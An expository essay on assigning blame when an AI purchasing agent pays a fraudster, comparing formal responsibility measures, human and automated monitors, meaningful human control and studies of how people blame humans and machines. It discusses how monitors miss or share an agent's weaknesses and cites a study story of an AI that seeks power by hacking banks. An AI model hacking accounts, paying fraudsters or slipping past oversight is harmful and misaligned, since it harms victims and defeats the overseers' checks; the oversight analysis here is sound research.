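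blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any alternative. A larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

Suppose the agent can pay at once, with a 0.3 probability of loss, or phone the supplier first, which reduces the probability to 0.05. It pays at once, so δ is 0.25. If phoning would have cost 2 units more and N is 10, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, but the cost is so high that little or no blame remains. They admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective, so one shouldn't read much into the exact figure.

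The calculation can use different probabilities from the ones the agent actually had. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe to drive, and a doctor may think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had. An investigator can do the same with a purchasing agent that assigned forgery a low probability only because it ignored a warning in its instructions.

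This measure depends only on beliefs before the act, so two copies of an agent that propose the same payment get the same score, even if a monitor blocks only one of them. That makes it a reasonable measure of what Rolffs called internal responsibility.

It gives a more doubtful result for the idle override. If the agent is certain that the fraudster will get the money anyway, δ is 0, so the agent has no blameworthiness for the loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this. In their example, an army will install its favourite candidate however people vote. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that someone who votes for that candidate has no blameworthiness for the result. They add that nobody could be certain of this in practice, so some blame would remain.

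They also say that Jones, in their version of Frankfurt's story, still intends the victim's death even if he is certain that Black would have brought it about. That would give us another way to criticise the agent, but their definition of intention doesn't seem to support this claim. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act if that outcome were already settled. An agent that is certain of the override already regards the loss as settled and proposes the payment anyway.

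### Causing what would have happened anyway

Beckers thinks it is unacceptable to give people a responsibility score of zero whenever they don't change the probability of the outcome. Suppose ten people form a firing squad, and each is sure that the others will shoot. None of them changes the probability that the prisoner dies, so under this scoring none would be responsible for killing him.

Braham and van Hees ask instead whether each person could have lowered the probability of *causing* the death. A member of the squad could have done that by not firing. But this test fails in another case. An assassin and his partner each control one switch on a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. He thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn hers on. If he turns his on, the explosion is certain, but the wiring makes his switch a cause only if hers is off, so he has a 40% chance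 of causing it. If he leaves his off, the explosion has a 60% chance of happening, and he would be one of its causes whenever it did, because leaving the switch off activates an extra detonator. Turning his switch on makes the explosion more likely but lowers his chance of causing it, so under this test he isn't responsible for the explosion, although he plainly is.

Beckers concludes that the probability of the harm should come first and the probability of causing it second. A party that caused a harm is responsible for it if at least one alternative meets either of these conditions:

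- The party believed that the alternative would have made the harm less likely.
- The party believed that the harm was equally likely either way, but that under the alternative it would have been less likely to cause the harm itself.

The members of the firing squad meet the second of these, and the assassin meets the first.

A party that isn't responsible has a degree of responsibility of 0. For anyone else, Beckers defines the degree, d, as

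d = [P(H | a) − P(H | a′)] + α × [P(a causes H) − P(a′ causes H)]

Here a is what the party did, and a′ is the alternative least likely to cause the harm among those that make the harm least likely. The probabilities are those the party assigned before it acted, and "causes" means CNESS-causes. If the second bracket is negative, it counts as zero. The weight α determines how much it matters that the party did the deed itself. Beckers doesn't give α a value. If α is 0, the formula measures only the difference in probability, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does when cost plays no part.

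### The idle override

Suppose the agent knows that the new account belongs to a fraudster, so it can be mistaken only about the override. If it has never heard of the override, it believes that paying makes the loss certain and declining prevents it, so the first bracket is 1 − 0. It also believes that it would cause the loss by paying and not by declining, so the second bracket is also 1 − 0, and the agent's degree is 1 + α.

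An agent that knows about the override believes the loss is certain either way, so the first bracket is 1 − 1, or 0. But only paying would make the agent a cause of the loss, so the second bracket is still 1, and the degree is α. More generally, if the agent thinks an override is in place with probability q, its degree is 1 − q + α.

The dispute about whether this agent is responsible is therefore about the value of α. Someone who fully accepts the familiar excuse "If I don't do it, somebody else will" should set α at 0. Rejecting the excuse entirely would require a different formula, one that doesn't discount for the override. Most people seem to give the excuse some weight but not accept it fully, which fits an α above 0.

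The manager gets a score of 0 because the override he installed never activated. Beckers similarly concludes that an assassin isn't responsible for a death if his bullet misses because another shooter's bullet has already brought the victim down, though the assassin's shooting is still blameworthy. The manager's readiness to steal likewise needs a separate judgement, which this formula can't provide.

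### A monitor that misses one payment in ten

Now suppose the monitor is honest and blocks 90% of harmful payments. The agent knows this and knows that the new account belongs to a fraudster. It proposes the payment, and the monitor misses it.

When the agent proposed the payment, it believed the probability of harm was 0.1, compared with 0 if it declined. It would be a cause of the harm whenever the payment got through, so the second bracket is also 0.1. Its degree of responsibility for the loss is 0.1 + 0.1α, or 0.1(1 + α).

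Suppose a human reviewer does the monitor's job and approves the payment despite thinking it is 30% likely to be harmful. Blocking it would have reduced the probability of harm to 0, so the first bracket is 0.3. If the payment was harmful, approving it would be a cause of the harm, so the reviewer's degree is 0.3(1 + α).

| Party | Rise in the probability of harm | Rise in the probability of causing it | Degree | Degree if α = 0.5 |
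| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent unaware of the override | 1 | 1 | 1 + α | 1.5 |
| Agent that thinks an override is 50% likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + α | 1.0 |
| Agent certain of the override | 0 | 1 | α | 0.5 |
| Agent that knows the monitor blocks 90% of harmful payments | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1(1 + α) | 0.15 |
| Reviewer who approves a payment that seems 30% likely to be harmful | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3(1 + α) | 0.45 |

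The reviewer's score is three times the agent's for any value of α, even though the agent knew about the fraud and the reviewer only suspected it. The agent's score is lower because it could expect someone to check its proposal, whereas nobody was going to check the reviewer's approval. In any chain of checks, the last party's score is not reduced for the chance that someone else will catch the problem.

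The ratio also doesn't measure relative blame, partly because Beckers leaves costs out of the formula. The reviewer thought the payment was 70% likely to be genuine, so blocking it would probably have delayed a supplier's money needlessly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would lower the reviewer's score for that reason.

The table also shows that if α is greater than 1/9, an agent that is certain of the override is more responsible than one that takes a 10% chance of getting a harmful payment past an honest monitor. This is hard to accept, because declining would have removed a risk in the monitor case but changed nothing in the override case. Anyone who finds this result wrong has a reason to keep α small.

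### Should a better monitor lower the agent's blame?

Suppose the company improves the monitor so that it blocks 99% of harmful payments. The agent makes the same proposal for the same reasons, and the payment gets through again. The agent's degree of responsibility for the loss is now 0.01(1 + α), a tenth of what it was.

That seems fair if the agent relied on the monitor in good faith. For example, it might have been unable to tell whether an invoice was genuine, noted its doubts and left the decision to a monitor that was better at spotting forgeries. It seems unfair if the agent wanted the fraudster to have the money, because having a good monitor in place doesn't make the agent any less dishonest.

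One solution is to apply the formula to a different outcome, the agent *proposing* a payment to a fraudster. The monitor doesn't affect this outcome because it acts only after the proposal, so the agent's degree for the proposal is 1 + α however good the monitor is. As with a blocked payment, the monitor then reduces the agent's responsibility for the loss but not for the decision.

Scoring each payment separately can also make an agent look better than it is. If an agent proposes ten harmful payments and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of blocking each, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who treats the ten proposals as a single course of action will give the agent a degree of about 0.65(1 + α) for the fraudster getting any money. Ten separate scores of 0.1(1 + α) would not show that the agent was more likely than not to get at least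 one payment through.

An agent that doesn't know about the 90% monitor has a degree of responsibility of 1 + α for the loss. Oddly, telling it about the monitor also cuts that degree by nine-tenths, even if the agent then does exactly the same thing. We can't correct this by using the probabilities the agent should have had, because 90% is the right figure. So for a dishonest agent, we should judge blame by the score for the proposal, because the score for the loss is a poor guide.

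### Dividing the blame within a group

Beckers's degrees aren't shares, because they needn't add up to 1 or any other meaningful total. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) look for a measure that can be divided among the parties. They start with 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they killed all the fish.

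Friedenberg and Halpern score the group first. They compare the probability of the harm with what it would have been if the members had coordinated, then lower the score according to how hard coordinating would have been. If no two fishermen share a language, for example, the group's score is low. They then divide the score among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. To find a member's share, they imagine the group forming one member at a time, note how much the score rises when that member joins, and average that rise over every possible order.

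They chose this method because it is the only one that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's score. Renaming the members must not change their shares. If a member adds more to every group in one situation than in another, its share in the first situation must be at least as large as its share in the second.

The method is easy to apply to the purchasing agent if we ignore costs. For someone who knows that the proposal is harmful and thinks the reviewer has a 10% chance of approving it, the probability of harm is 0.1. Either party alone could have reduced it to 0. Whichever joins first therefore adds 0.1, the other adds nothing, and each has a share of 0.05.

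In the idle override, neither party could have prevented the loss alone. If the agent had declined, the override would have fired, and if the manager had removed the override, the agent would still have paid. Together they could have prevented it, so the group's score is 1 and each has a share of one half. The manager therefore has as much blame as the agent, whereas he scored 0 on Beckers's formula. Equal blame may be closer to what people think of him, but the method produces it by leaving out which of the two sent the money.

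The cost of acting differently can change a party's share. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone thinks should pass. A member's share is about 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and about 0.120 if it would have cost her 500. The group's total is about 0.390 in both cases.

Some philosophers would object to dividing the blame at all. David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite share. This objection is fair for large organisations but less convincing for two parties who each made one identifiable decision.

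### Responsibility as the power to prevent

The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and several co-authors use a simpler test, in which a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome *whatever anyone else did*. The test doesn't involve causes or degrees of responsibility. They present it as a version of Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities, although Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it.

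When a reviewer approves a harmful payment, the agent and the reviewer are both responsible under this test, because the agent could have prevented the loss by declining and the reviewer by blocking the payment. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion of responsibility. Their example is a river in which the fish die only if two factories both pollute it. Diffusion is a problem because each factory can pollute and then blame the other, even though there are more people to hold to account.

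The idle override creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. The manager first decides whether to install the override, and the agent then decides whether to pay the fraudster. The manager could not have guaranteed that the payment was prevented, because the agent could have paid even without the override. Once the override was in place, the agent could not have guaranteed it either. Jiang and Naumov find the same structure in American states where a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies, and neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed a different outcome.

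In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who is responsible for a responsibility gap. Suppose either of two factories has enough pollutant to kill the fish, and factory A decides before factory B. If A pollutes, nobody is responsible for the dead fish, because B could have killed them anyway. But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

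By the same reasoning, the manager has second-order responsibility for the theft. If he had not installed the override, the agent could have prevented the loss and would have been responsible for causing it. He is like the conference organiser in another of their examples, who assigns nobody to review a paper and is therefore the reason no reviewer has failed to do the job.

The order of the decisions matters, though. If the manager had committed himself to nothing and waited to see the agent's proposal, the agent would have decided first. By paying the fraudster, it would have taken away the manager's chance to be the one who decided, so the agent would have had the second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n parties each act once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at the nth order or below.

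Being able to prevent a harm is different from being at fault for it, so this test is more useful for identifying who could have stopped a harm than for deciding whom to blame. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop hit him from behind. Under this test, the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver isn't, because the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. Yet he braked because he was trying to obey the law.

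### Systems without gaps or diffusion

Two theorems show that a system of checks must meet a demanding condition to avoid both gaps and diffusion, so that exactly one party is responsible for whatever happens. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao consider decisions with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that such a system has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however events unfold, a single party can at some point secure either outcome alone. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they prove that a system in which the parties act one after another can avoid diffusion only if it is also an elected dictatorship. With just two parties, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

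An agent and a reviewer who can only approve or block its payments don't form an elected dictatorship. If a payment goes through, both are responsible for it. If the agent proposes nothing and a genuine supplier goes unpaid, neither is, because the agent couldn't have guaranteed the reviewer's approval and the reviewer had nothing to approve. (Jiang and Naumov count only harmful outcomes, so if the only harm in question is a payment to a fraudster, this system has diffusion but no gap.)

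The company could remove both problems by letting the reviewer replace payments as well as block them. The reviewer could then secure any result, whatever the agent proposed, and would be solely responsible for every result, including payments the reviewer merely approved. But the agent would never be responsible for anything, because its proposals would only be advice. With more people, the company could instead have the agent send each payment to one of two managers, who would decide it alone. Neither manager would be a dictator overall, and exactly one of them would always be responsible, but the agent never would be.

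The theorems have exceptions. A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter can guarantee the result, which leaves a gap. The theorem about gaps also fails if there are three possible outcomes, and it needs changing when some parties lack information. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is longer. He could have drawn the long one, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for drawing the short one. They therefore require that a responsible party *knew* which strategy would work. An agent that can't tell a genuine account from a forged one is in Bob's position. It could have chosen the right account, but under this stricter test it isn't responsible for the supplier not being paid.

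Checking whether a large system has these problems is also hard. Jiang and Naumov show that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete. Both checks are at least as hard as any problem in NP, so unless P = NP, no method can do them efficiently in every case. A company with one agent and two reviewers can list the possibilities, but one with dozens of agents checking each other probably can't.

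### What the calculations take for granted

All the formulas that use probabilities require an estimate of what each party believed. An investigator can ask a human reviewer, though the answer may be self-serving. With a language model, it isn't obvious what counts as a belief. The investigator could ask the model how likely the payment was to be harmful, or infer this from how it behaves when the evidence changes, and the two methods might give different numbers. Since the agent's degree in the idle override ranges from α to 1 + α depending only on what it believed, this uncertainty can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

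The most important assumption is that the agent already meets the control condition, which Beckers takes for granted whenever a program runs correctly. Suppose the manager has rewritten the agent's decision process so that the agent knowingly proposes paying a fraudster. If the agent believes that declining would have prevented the loss, the formula gives it a degree of responsibility of 1 + α, the same as if nobody had tampered with it.

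An investigator could avoid this by giving the altered agent only one available action in the model. Its degree would then be 0, because there would be no alternative to compare that action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same choice with someone who acts at gunpoint. If the model includes the option to refuse and die, he counts as having intended what he did, but if it includes no other option, he doesn't. In both cases, the investigator settles the question of control by choosing which actions to include, before calculating anything.

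Human reviewers can lack control too. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a system in a task that ended in a drone crash. Those with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice. These feelings don't prove that they were less responsible. But if an investigator wrote "block" into the model as an available action, a reviewer who suspected a payment would still score 0.3(1 + α) even with no workable way to block it.

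## What the controller answers for, and how people assign the blame

When a reviewer approves a bad payment, people may well blame the reviewer, even one who had no workable way to block it. Whether that is fair depends on which mistake the reviewer made and what the reviewer could have done.

### Bad interventions and missed interventions

A controller can err by overriding a sound choice (a bad intervention) or by letting a bad choice through (a missed intervention). *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses these terms for cars in which one driver monitors another, but they apply equally well to payments.

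Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and the agent phones the number on file, confirms the change and proposes paying the new account. If an honest manager's monitor swaps the old account back in, the money goes to an account the supplier no longer uses. This is a bad intervention, and only the controller has made a mistake. In a missed intervention, the agent and the controller both make mistakes, as when the agent proposes paying a fraudster's account and the monitor approves the payment.

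A controller who tries harder to avoid one of these errors will usually make more of the other. Suppose a wrongly approved payment loses $4,800, and a wrongly blocked one costs $200 in late fees and phone calls. To minimize the expected cost, a reviewer should block any payment that seems more than 4% likely to be fraudulent, because the expected losses from approving and blocking are equal at 4% (0.04 × $4,800 = 0.96 × $200). Among payments that seem 5% likely to be fraudulent, this reviewer will block about 19 genuine ones for every fraudulent one. The reviewer isn't at fault for any of these blocks, even though nearly all of them override an agent that was right. By the same standard, a reviewer who approves a payment that seems 30% likely to be fraudulent is at fault even before anyone knows whether it was.

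### What makes a controller culpable

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give conditions for blame that resemble those for moral responsibility. The person must have caused the harm, must have known or should have known that it was wrong, and must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Whether someone whose job is to step in meets the causation and knowledge conditions depends largely on their authority, information, time and real ability to act.

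Lacking authority excuses a failure to block a bad action, but adds to the fault of blocking a good one. A clerk who sees a forged invoice on a colleague's screen should probably say something, but can't be at fault for failing to block the payment if only the manager may block it. A clerk who uses the manager's password to block a genuine payment is at fault partly because the decision was the manager's to make.

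A controller's responsibility for approving an action or intervening in it depends partly on the information available. A reviewer whose screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount can't see that the supplier's account has changed, and so has an excuse for approving the payment. A controller who replaces actions has more to check than one who only blocks them. Blocking the payment requires a reason to doubt the new account, while sending it to the old account instead also requires a reason to think that the old account is right.

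The controller also needs time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a check made after the payment or message has gone out comes too late to control anything. But a rushed reviewer can often block the action first and investigate afterwards, so lack of time is a good excuse for approving a doubtful payment only if delaying it would also have caused significant harm.

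Finally, the intervention has to work. If the "block" button only records an objection while the payment goes ahead, the reviewer has no control over the payment but still has a duty to object. Someone who intervened badly can rarely use this condition as a defense, since the intervention did change what happened.

A controller who lacked one of these things may still be to blame for an earlier choice, like Tom, who got drunk and then punched someone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the earlier choice may be someone else's. In their example, safety officers at an industrial plant fail to put safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The people operating the plant have an excuse, but the safety officers are indirectly to blame. Similarly, a manager who sends a reviewer 500 payments an hour leaves the reviewer about seven seconds for each, so the manager is a better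 candidate for blame than the reviewer.

Outsiders often lack the facts to judge this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only 6 made clear at what point anyone could stop it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have unpublished controls. Still, a reader with only these documents could usually learn that an agent keeps logs, but not whether its overseer could have intervened in time.

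### Partner or instrument

The philosopher Sven Nyholm says systems such as self-driving cars have *supervised agency*. They pursue goals on their own within limits, while a supervisor can stop them or take over. Nyholm argues that the human and the machine are acting together, so we should judge them as we judge people who act together. He compares them to an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult is responsible despite doing very little. The manager who supervises a purchasing agent would be in the adult's position.

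Opponents accept that such systems have supervised agency, but deny that this amounts to acting together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side aren't taking a walk together. On Michael Bratman's account of joint action, each person must intend that *they* do it, their plans must fit together, and both must know this. A purchasing agent can do its job without any such intention, because it only has to aim at paying invoices while the manager aims at having them paid.

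On this opposing view, the manager uses the agent as an instrument, much as the police use a dog. The dog also acts on its own, and people already have norms for such cases. A trainer must prepare the dog properly and warn its handler of the risks. A handler must not use it where it is likely to hurt bystanders. If both were careful and the dog still bites someone, the bite may be an accident that is nobody's fault.

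Both views place blame on the human, but the instrument view is more useful to an investigator. It makes the manager's culpability depend on whether the agent was suitable for the job and whether the manager supervised it as closely as its risks required. The comparison with the robbery is less helpful because the adult intends to commit a crime and would be at fault however carefully he supervised the child, so it fits a dishonest manager better than an honest one. Neither comparison would be adequate if the AI agent were a moral agent, since the manager would then be more like an employer.

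### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Some philosophers fear that autonomous machines will cause harm for which nobody can be blamed. The machine isn't a moral agent, and the people around it could neither foresee nor prevent what it did. They call this a responsibility gap. (Jiang and Naumov used the same term for something else, a situation in which nobody had the power to guarantee a different outcome.)

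Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven responded with a theory of *meaningful human control*. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes its two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

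An agent that always pays the account on the newest invoice fails the first condition. The manager wants to pay the supplier, but the agent would pay a new account even if there were evidence that it belonged to a fraudster. If nobody at the company or the software firm knows how the agent handles changed accounts, the arrangement fails the second condition, even if every payment is correct. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent act. A manager who approves every payment without understanding any of them could still lack meaningful control.

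It matters which human reasons the system tracks. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons that bear on the next moment from broader plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly while ignoring its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A purchasing agent could meet every deadline but neglect the company's reason for paying on time, which is to keep its suppliers' trust.

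Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. A gap would require blame to be fitting when nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that in each supposed gap, either nobody deserves blame because the harm was an accident, or somebody deserves it indirectly.

This argument succeeds partly because of how it defines a gap. Someone could regret that a serious harm has no culprit, and think its victims have lost something, without claiming that blame would be fitting. But the argument gives investigators a good reason to look for an earlier choice before concluding that nobody is at fault. It also explains why the dishonest manager can't escape blame by having software pay the fraudster.

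Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*, in which an agent has less control than the moral control it should have or imitate. They measure this gap by risk. A drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, while a careful driver suddenly dazzled by the sun does not, even if both hit someone. An agent that can pay changed accounts without a working check has a control gap from its first day, even if no forger ever writes to the company. The people who build, run and regulate the agent have a duty to close the gap, and they can fail in that duty before anything goes wrong.

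### Control before and after the run

Having a person approve every action would close a control gap but remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, which moves much of the controller's work to before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, the person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person reads the record and revises the instructions. People still intervene during the run, but mainly when a stopping condition is met.

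Their main example is a secretary agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone checking each refusal separately might have approved them all. The leader may not think to protect time for students until she sees the pattern.

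This changes what counts as the controller's mistake. Suppose a manager isn't watching when the purchasing agent pays a fraudster. On this account, she isn't at fault merely for failing to stop that payment. She would be at fault if she should have written a rule about changed accounts and didn't, or if she never read the logs showing that the agent had been skipping its phone calls. She would also be at fault if the agent had stopped to ask about the account and she had approved the payment without checking, which is the only one of these failures that happens at the moment of action.

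If she did none of these things, she must still explain and justify to the people affected how she ran the agent. Baum and colleagues call this duty *strict moral answerability*, and it applies even if she did nothing wrong. She may be able to show that her instructions were adequate, or admit that they fell short but explain why she couldn't have known. Blaming her is appropriate only if her answer fails. If the software ignored a rule she had written properly, its provider has to answer. Baum and colleagues don't divide answerability into shares, so the manager and the provider can both owe a full answer for the same payment.

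David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the opportunity can come earlier, because someone who takes precautions against a type of harm is already responding to the reasons against it. This seems right if we demand only an explanation, which is a modest thing to ask of someone who chose to run the agent. It would be a weak basis for blame, since some harms happen despite every reasonable precaution.

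Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has a practical weakness. A company can write instructions and schedule reviews that look like control even if nobody reads the logs carefully. They think people shouldn't deploy a high-risk agent until they can oversee it properly. Their analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents, so it doesn't settle cases such as Claude Code, where several parties share the controller's power.

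### When the monitor is a program

A controller who installs an automated monitor delegates the decision to intervene. If the monitor approves a fraudulent payment, its approval helps cause the loss, but on most views the monitor isn't a moral agent and so can't be at fault. The controller's culpability then depends mainly on how they chose, tested and adjusted the monitor. Their authority, information, time and ability still matter, but as they were during that earlier work rather than when the payment was approved. A manager who had months to test the monitor can't use the fact that it approved the payment in half a second as an excuse for not stopping it.

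The manager usually can't predict which bad payments the monitor will miss, but can often predict roughly how many. Suppose an agent proposes 40 payments of $4,800 each to fraudsters in a year, and the monitor misses one in ten. The company should expect to lose about four payments, or $19,200. A manager who knew both rates could have foreseen that loss and needs a justification for accepting it, for example that a stricter monitor would have cost the company more by blocking genuine payments.

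Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a forgery has a 10% chance of fooling the agent and a 10% chance of fooling the monitor. If these chances are independent, 1% of forgeries get past both. If the monitor runs on the same model and the same forgeries fool it, up to 10% could get past both. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems that produce the evidence used to justify their own actions, and only 4 of their 63 documents clearly showed whether the check was independent. If a manager never asked whether the monitor was independent, being surprised by the failure is a weak excuse.

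Automated monitors also intervene wrongly, and the controller may again be blameless if the monitor's strictness was reasonable. But a monitor that replaces actions needs closer supervision than one that blocks them, because its mistakes take effect at once. A supplier whose payment is wrongly blocked will probably complain before any money has moved, whereas a wrong replacement payment has already gone to the wrong account.

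### The overseer as crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, who had little real control, and so protect the technology and its makers. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for such an operator, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Partially automated cars are a likely example. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) note that people seem to hold the driver primarily responsible when such a car crashes. Yet drivers have trouble taking over immediately when the automation fails, and Beckers and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect them to stay vigilant enough to do so. (This is Niek Beckers, not the Beckers whose formula gives degrees of responsibility.)

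In *Don't blame me*, 274 people took on a similar job and then judged themselves. Each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty and had up to seven seconds to pick an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system let some people choose any of them and limited others to four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

Overseers with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of actions made no significant difference to how responsible they held the system's developer, so the overseers who felt less responsible didn't shift that responsibility to the developer.

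The researchers warn that a designer could add a useless second option so that overseers feel responsible without having any real control. The participants could already refuse every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing wouldn't have saved the drone. An overseer who feels responsible may have had only the appearance of a choice, so that feeling is weak evidence of culpability.

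### Blaming human and machine drivers

If overseers are crumple zones, people would blame a human more than a machine for the same failure. Awad and colleagues tested this by having 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers. The first drove, while the second monitored and could take over. Each driver was a human or a machine, depending on the participant's group, and every participant read two stories. In the bad intervention, the first driver was on a safe course and the second took over and swerved into a pedestrian. In the missed intervention, the first driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second did nothing.

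Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings, which didn't differ significantly.

| First driver | Monitor | Bad intervention: first driver | Bad intervention: monitor | Missed intervention: first driver | Missed intervention: monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Human | 16.2 | 86.9 | 57.2 | 72.7 |
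| Human | Machine | 19.3 | 83.9 | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Human | Human | 21.4 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine | Machine | 22.1 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Participants blamed humans and machines about equally for bad interventions. In cars that combined the two, Awad and colleagues report average blame of 53.4 for humans and 49.8 for machines, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages are low because they include the first drivers, who had done nothing wrong. Blame was also similar for monitors that wrongly took over, at 86.9 for the human and 83.9 for the machine.

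After a missed intervention, the humans in these mixed cars scored between 73 and 78, and the machines between 53 and 57. Almost all of the difference comes from the machines, which scored 11 to 15 points lower when they shared the car with a human than when they shared it with another machine, although they behaved identically. Humans scored about the same with either kind of partner.

This supports only half of Elish's idea. People blame the machine less when a human is present, but they don't shift that blame to the human. That could change if they had to divide a fixed amount, such as a sum of compensation, between the human and the machine's maker, because reducing the maker's share would increase the human's.

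Awad and Levine (2020) published these results together with later studies. The gap between human and machine after a missed intervention was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but under 4 in a study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was 10.7 points when 375 people recruited online read the story as a realistic news article, but only 2.6 when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. The direction of the gap is well supported, but the gap was much smaller in the sample that best reflects the public.

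It isn't clear why people go easier on the machine. They rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so they don't seem to be excusing a driver they consider less able. Awad and Levine suggest that people may be unsure whether a machine can be blamed at all. But that uncertainty alone wouldn't explain why people blamed the machine as much as a human when only the machine made a mistake.

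### Users, developers and machines acting alone

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories in which a single driver's mistake caused a crash. They blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. People may therefore be lenient towards a machine only when a human also made a mistake.

People can also hold the human less responsible as the machine does more. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement increased, their ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the AI system's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The human's authority also differed between the stories, so participants may reasonably have assigned less responsibility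 to someone with less control. This difference makes the result hard to compare with the car studies, in which the human's role as monitor stayed the same.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies in which people in the UK and the US read stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. The stories differed in who decided on the hacking and who carried it out, and some swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

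| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human orders the hacking, and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders the hacking, and the human does it | 87 | 57 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When both parties knew about the hacking, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. When one party had asked only for money, people blamed whichever party chose the crime. Judgements of who caused the loss followed the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as having little freedom to refuse an order that a human could have refused.

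In another story, the AI chose to seek power and hacked the banks to fund that goal. People blamed it no more than when a user had asked it for money, so having its own goal added little to the blame when the AI already chose the method.

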